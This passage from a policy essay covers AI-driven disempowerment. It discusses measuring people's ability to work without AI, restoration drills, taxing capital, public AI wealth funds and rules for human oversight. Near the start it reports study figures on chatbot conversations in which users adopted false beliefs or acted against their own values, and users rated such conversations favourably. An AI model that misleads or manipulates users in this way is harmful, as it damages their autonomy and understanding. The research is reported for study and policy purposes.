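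These are rates of potential harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. The severe rates could be too high. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 77 in every 100,000, so if Claude wrongly labelled 40 in every 100,000 conversations as severe, more than half of the conversations labelled severe would be mistakes. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level on a four-level scale, which is too loose to rule this out. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

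The trend is also uncertain. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

The ratings are good evidence for measuring a society's capacity to adapt separately from user satisfaction, which can rise along with harm. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

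However, the study does not measure the capacity to adapt, and it states that its definition concerns outcomes. In its example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing power. This definition is sensible for judging a conversation, but a society also needs to know what would happen if GPS failed. The study also examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether, over a year, a person becomes less able to make decisions alone.

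### Performance without AI, response times and drills

Testing how well people work without AI is one of the best measures available. A benefits office could switch off the software, give its staff a random sample of old claims and compare their decisions with an expert panel's. Skill can decline while the AI keeps the service running well, so this test can reveal a problem before claimants suffer. The studies of endoscopists, though small, show that such measurements are possible in real workplaces.

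Each test round must include enough claims to detect a drop in accuracy. If staff decide 100 claims in each round, a fall from 90% correct to 80% is about twice the standard error, which is just enough to notice. With 20 claims, the same fall is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The office should also test recent recruits separately, since experienced staff could keep the average high for years.

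A second good measure is the time from a warning to a response that has taken effect. It captures the whole of adaptive capacity, from noticing a problem to acting on it. What matters is how this compares with the time available:

safety margin = time from warning to damage − time from warning to working response

Some dated records already show how long a response took, but the figure depends on which event counts as the start. The PHP developers released their fix 71 days after researchers reported a working attack, but about two years after a colleague first noticed part of the problem. Organisations should therefore record the dates of both the first sign and the first proof of danger.

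A measure of response time should include warnings that nobody has acted on. Suppose an office receives ten warnings, deals with four of them in six months each, and has still not dealt with the other six after three years. The average for completed responses is six months, but the median for all ten is more than three years. Analysts can also group response times by the kind of change, which helps to distinguish adapting from transforming. The office might revise its guidance in two months, while the legislature takes two years to amend the law and ten to replace the benefits system. Quick revisions to guidance would be little evidence that the benefits system could be replaced quickly.

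Drills in restoring human operation provide the most direct test of whether people could go back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation to do so. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, of which 300 are urgent, and its staff can decide 240 without AI:

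urgent claims covered = 240 ÷ 300 = 80%

The office could then hire or train enough people to close the gap, without keeping staff for all 1,000 claims. Wikimedia's regular switches between data centres show that an organisation can practise on a live service, although a drill for the benefits office would have to move work from machines to people rather than between machines.

Failing a drill isn't always bad. No modern country could return to horse-drawn transport, and few people would want it to. An office therefore has to decide beforehand which functions people must be able to take back. A drill also tests the old arrangement, so it can't show whether a country could build a good new one. Small trials of new institutions would be better evidence of that.

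All three measures would become less reliable if managers' pay or reputation depended on them.

| Measure | How people could distort it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without AI | Train staff for the test, or enter only the best people | Choose people and cases at random, and keep the cases secret |
| Time from warning to response | Log warnings late, or announce a rule that changes nothing | Let outsiders log warnings, and stop the clock only when the response works |
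| Restoration drills | Hold them on quiet days, with extra staff on duty | Have outside examiners choose the date at short notice |

A requirement for a minimum number of human decision-makers would be even easier to meet on paper. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider such minimums for democratic governance, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. A ministry could comply by appointing three people who approve every AI recommendation within seconds. If those people also had to catch planted errors and decide some cases without AI, their presence would be better evidence that they could still reject the AI's recommendations.

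## Proposals for deliberate institutional change

A country whose wages are shrinking has to find another way to fund its schools and support its people. Researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed taxing capital or AI instead of work, giving citizens a share in capital, and requiring that humans take part in important decisions. Some of these proposals would preserve existing institutions, and others would replace them.

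### Tax revenue when wages shrink

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Workers receive 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%:

revenue = 0.30 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 18 + 6 = 24

If AI cuts labour's share to 30% and output stays the same, revenue falls to 9 + 10.5 = 19.5. To restore it, the government has to tax capital more heavily:

tax rate on capital = (24 − 9) ÷ 70 ≈ 21.4%

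This assumes that capital stays where it is. If the higher tax drove away a tenth of capital income, the rate would have to be 23.8%.

AI would probably raise output too. If output doubles while labour's share falls to 30%, the old tax rates bring in 39 units, 18 from labour and 21 from capital. With labour's share at 30%, a 23% rise in output would be enough to keep revenue at 24. The State of AI describes an Anthropic scenario in which labour's share falls from 60% to 45.2%, output is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and total wages barely change. At the old rates, revenue would rise from 24 to nearly 29. Falling wages therefore need not bankrupt a state. But if the cost of public services doubled along with output, the government would need 48 units, and the tax on capital would again have to be 21.4%.

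### What a government should tax

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) advises against starting with a higher general tax on capital. It distinguishes the normal return, which investors need before they will invest, from rent, which is any return above that. If investors need 5% a year to build a data centre and it earns 12%, the other 7 points are rent. Taxing the 5% would stop some data centres from being built, while taxing the rent would not. In practice, it is hard to tell rent from a reward for taking risks.

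As wages shrink, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. With a 25% tax on spending, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, so the tax works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, and it doesn't discourage new investment. By this reasoning, a government could tax the AI services that households buy, but should usually avoid taxing the computers and robots that firms use in production. A flat tax on spending weighs heavily on people who spend all they earn, so Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal payment to everyone.

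Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly, because a consumption tax would miss most of the economy. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate is about 4%, which is a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. A different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption raises it to about 11%. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the 4% tax brings in less than the 11% tax for the first fourteen years and more after that.

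This model assumes that a government can still collect taxes from AI systems that own all the capital and wants to spend the money on people. The argument about gradual disempowerment gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. The earlier shift to consumption taxes is more familiar because many countries already have a value-added tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that governments invented new taxes after past economic changes, though sometimes late.

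### Giving citizens a share in capital

The largest proposal of 2026, a bill from the American senator Bernie Sanders, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, and put those shares in a public fund. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the bill covers any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, which includes a great many firms. Companies would also have to separate their AI business from the rest. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the United States more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that harm the public.

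OpenAI favours a smaller stake. Gardels explains in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the company's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a public wealth fund without specifying how to fill it. Quartz (2026) reports a later idea for each major American AI developer to contribute 5% of its shares. If these were the companies in the Sanders bill, the fund would be worth $700 billion and could pay each person about $100 a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. A fund that kept all these shares would own between a fifth and a quarter of each company after ten years. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes.

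Anthropic prefers accounts that individuals own. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the company supports universal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

Critics doubt that the public would get a good deal. Fortune (2026) argues that a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout, and cites OpenAI's projection of a $14 billion loss in 2026. That objection is much stronger if the government pays for its shares than if it receives them free. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. The suggestion is plausible, since a government that owns half of a company loses money when it restricts that company's products.

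### What Alaska and Norway show

Alaska has put part of its oil income into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part time. This is evidence against the fear that a citizens' dividend makes people stop working. But Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, so it provides little evidence about a society in which most income comes from such payments.

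Norway's much larger fund pays no dividend to individuals. It invests oil income abroad, across thousands of companies, and the government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year on average. The Sanders fund would hold only AI companies and pay out 5%. At Norway's 3% rate, its first dividend would be about $620. If the companies' value fell, a fund that owned half their shares would lose value too, and its dividend would shrink, although Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

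The oil funds of Alaska and Norway show that a government can save a windfall for decades. However, their oil was on public land or under the sea, whereas an AI fund would need shares that private investors own. Norway also taxes its workers heavily, so its government still depends on them.

### Requiring people to take part in decisions

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies will lose their reason to invest in people once AI does the work, much as rulers of some oil states did. They want developers to build tools that need human judgement, and models that individuals and small firms can adapt to their own knowledge. They expect this to keep people economically useful for some years longer, though not indefinitely, which would give more of them time to acquire a stake in the AI economy.

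They also want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, holding senior executive posts and sitting on boards. Such a ban would burden few companies now, because few yet want to give AI these roles. But a person could own a company on paper and let AI make every payment. To prevent this, the law would also have to specify which payments and contracts need a person's decision.

Kulveit and colleagues consider broader rules that require human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. A country might also fall behind if it enforced the rules while others did not. Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting the minimum human role separately for each field, according to what makes its decisions legitimate and reversible. An army might need a person to authorise every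 strike, while a benefits office might need one only for refusals.

The cost depends heavily on how many decisions the rule covers. Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, or about 48 people working seven hours each. Reviewing only the 50 refusals that claimants contest would take three people. The narrower rule leaves out anyone who doesn't know how to appeal, so the office should also review a random sample of other claims.

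Requiring human oversight by law doesn't ensure that it is effective. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, surveyed 41 human oversight policies in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Reviewers would at least need enough time, the authority to overrule the software and regular practice making decisions without it.

### The shifted-burden argument

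Redistribution could leave people well off but with little influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people who can no longer rely on the economy to serve them rely on the state instead. If AI companies fund the state, it becomes less dependent on its citizens at the same time.

The tax example shows how this could happen. Suppose the government keeps spending 24 units on services and also pays 20 units to workers, raising the tax on capital to cover both.

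| Economy | Tax on capital | Share of revenue from wages | Share of workers' income from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 100, labour share 60%, no payment | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Output 200, labour share 30%, payment of 20 | 18.6% | 41% | 32% |
| Output 200, labour share 5%, payment of 20 | 21.6% | 7% | 74% |

In the middle row, workers have 62 units after tax, up from 42 at the start. They are better off, but a general strike would threaten much less of the government's revenue. In the bottom row it would threaten almost none, and the government could pressure workers by threatening to cut the payment.

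This is a good argument against relying on redistribution alone, but not against redistribution itself. Without it, people who had lost their wages would depend on charity or on the owners of AI, over whom they have even less control. The dependence is also more dangerous when a government can easily stop the payments.

A constitutional right to AI income would make the payments harder to stop. Drago and Laine suggest requiring governments to meet basic needs, although they warn that institutional solutions alone won't be stable. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid from it. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Such a right would therefore have to protect the payment itself, and would still depend on officials obeying the courts.

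Dispersed ownership makes people less dependent on a yearly budget. If citizens hold shares in their own names, a government can take that income away only by confiscating the shares or taxing them heavily, which is more visible than cutting a dividend it pays. But poorer people may have to sell their shares, and Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans already own 93% of equities. Even people who keep their shares may lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. A fund or account that keeps buying into new companies would reduce this problem. Small shareholders also have few votes each, so they need some way to vote together.

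People can also defend the payments by voting, since the right to vote does not depend on having a job. Alaskans elected a governor in 2018 who had promised much larger dividends, but the legislature did not restore the full formula, so voting gave them only partial protection. Kulveit and colleagues add that giving voters more power would help less if AI increasingly shaped what voters believed. Rights, shares and votes fail in different ways, so a government would find it harder to remove all three than any one of them.

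### Adapting or transforming

The table uses Folke and colleagues' boundary, under which a society transforms when it crosses a threshold and can't easily go back.

| Proposal | Adapting or transforming | Who could enact it | Main cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift taxes from wages to consumption | Adapting | A legislature | Existing savings buy less | Yes, by changing the rates |
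| Live mainly on taxing capital or AI | Transforming, if wages could no longer fund the state | A legislature, ideally with other countries | Less investment, or capital moves abroad | The rates can change, but lost wages may not return |
| Give people individual capital accounts | Adapting, while most people still live on wages | A legislature, with public money or company contributions | Spending on other services, or a loss to shareholders | New deposits can stop, but taking back shares is hard |
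| Take half of AI companies into a public fund | Transforming, if people come to live on the dividend | In the US, Congress, if the courts allow it | Shareholders lose half their stake, and investors may fear a repeat | The fund could sell its shares, but people would lose the dividend |
| Require people in important decisions | Adapting | Legislatures, regulators or organisations themselves | Slower decisions and more staff | Yes, by repealing the rule |

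A proposal can shift from adaptation to transformation as its scale grows. A dividend of $100 a year would leave the American welfare system as it is, but one that replaced most wages would make the government the main source of people's income. A rule that keeps judges in charge of a court is adaptation because it preserves the present arrangement, even if everything around the court has changed.

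### Acting early, waiting and running trials

Korinek and Lockwood favour preparing early, partly because government-owned shares in AI companies act as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but taxes on wages still fund the state. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should rise in value just as wage tax revenue falls. Early on, workers also still have bargaining power, and shares may be cheaper before AI companies become more valuable.

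Acting early also risks locking in a mistake, and it is hard to guarantee that Sanders's tax would be imposed only once. An unexpected tax on existing capital does little economic harm in theory, because the investment has already happened, but investors who have paid it once may expect it again and build less. Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical for this reason.

Anthropic's economic framework of June 2026 proposes stronger measures as unemployment rises. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises its three levels: capital accounts and wage insurance now, expanded unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches the level of a recession, and universal payments and new taxes only if it goes far beyond that. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic lists options for the worst case but doesn't yet advocate any of them.

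Waiting avoids spending money on a crisis that may not come, but unemployment is a poor trigger on its own because people who lose good jobs may take worse ones. In the Anthropic scenario described earlier, almost all the gains go to owners of capital even though total wages don't fall. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls high unemployment the strongest single signal but says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income.

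A legislature could reduce the delay by agreeing on the response beforehand. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. Taxes could work the same way. With output at 100, this rule would keep revenue at 24:

tax rate on capital = (24 − 0.30 × labour's share) ÷ (100 − labour's share)

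The rate would rise to 18% when labour's share fell to 50%, and to 20% when it fell to 40%. Companies could still lobby for repeal, but they would have to get an existing law changed instead of just blocking a new one. The rule would need reliable figures for labour's share, because a firm's owner can often choose whether to take income as wages or as profit.

Small reversible trials cost less than national reforms and let governments correct some mistakes before they spread. Anthropic has committed $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects, according to *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). A city could give some residents capital accounts and see how many sell their shares, or let half of its benefits offices use the narrower review rule and compare the errors. But a trial can't show how a national tax would affect investment,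 and people may treat a two-year payment differently from a permanent one. A city's trial also can't show whether a government would keep paying workers if it no longer needed them.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines scenarios with different mixes of faster growth, job losses and income shifting to capital, and stresses how uncertain all of them are. This uncertainty is a reason to decide the timing of each measure separately. Governments can test review rules now and repeal them if they fail, and they can pass a tax trigger that takes effect only if labour's share of income falls. Public ownership is harder to reverse, so building it up by 2.5% a year seems safer than taking half at once, provided the law protects people's dividends before they come to depend on them.
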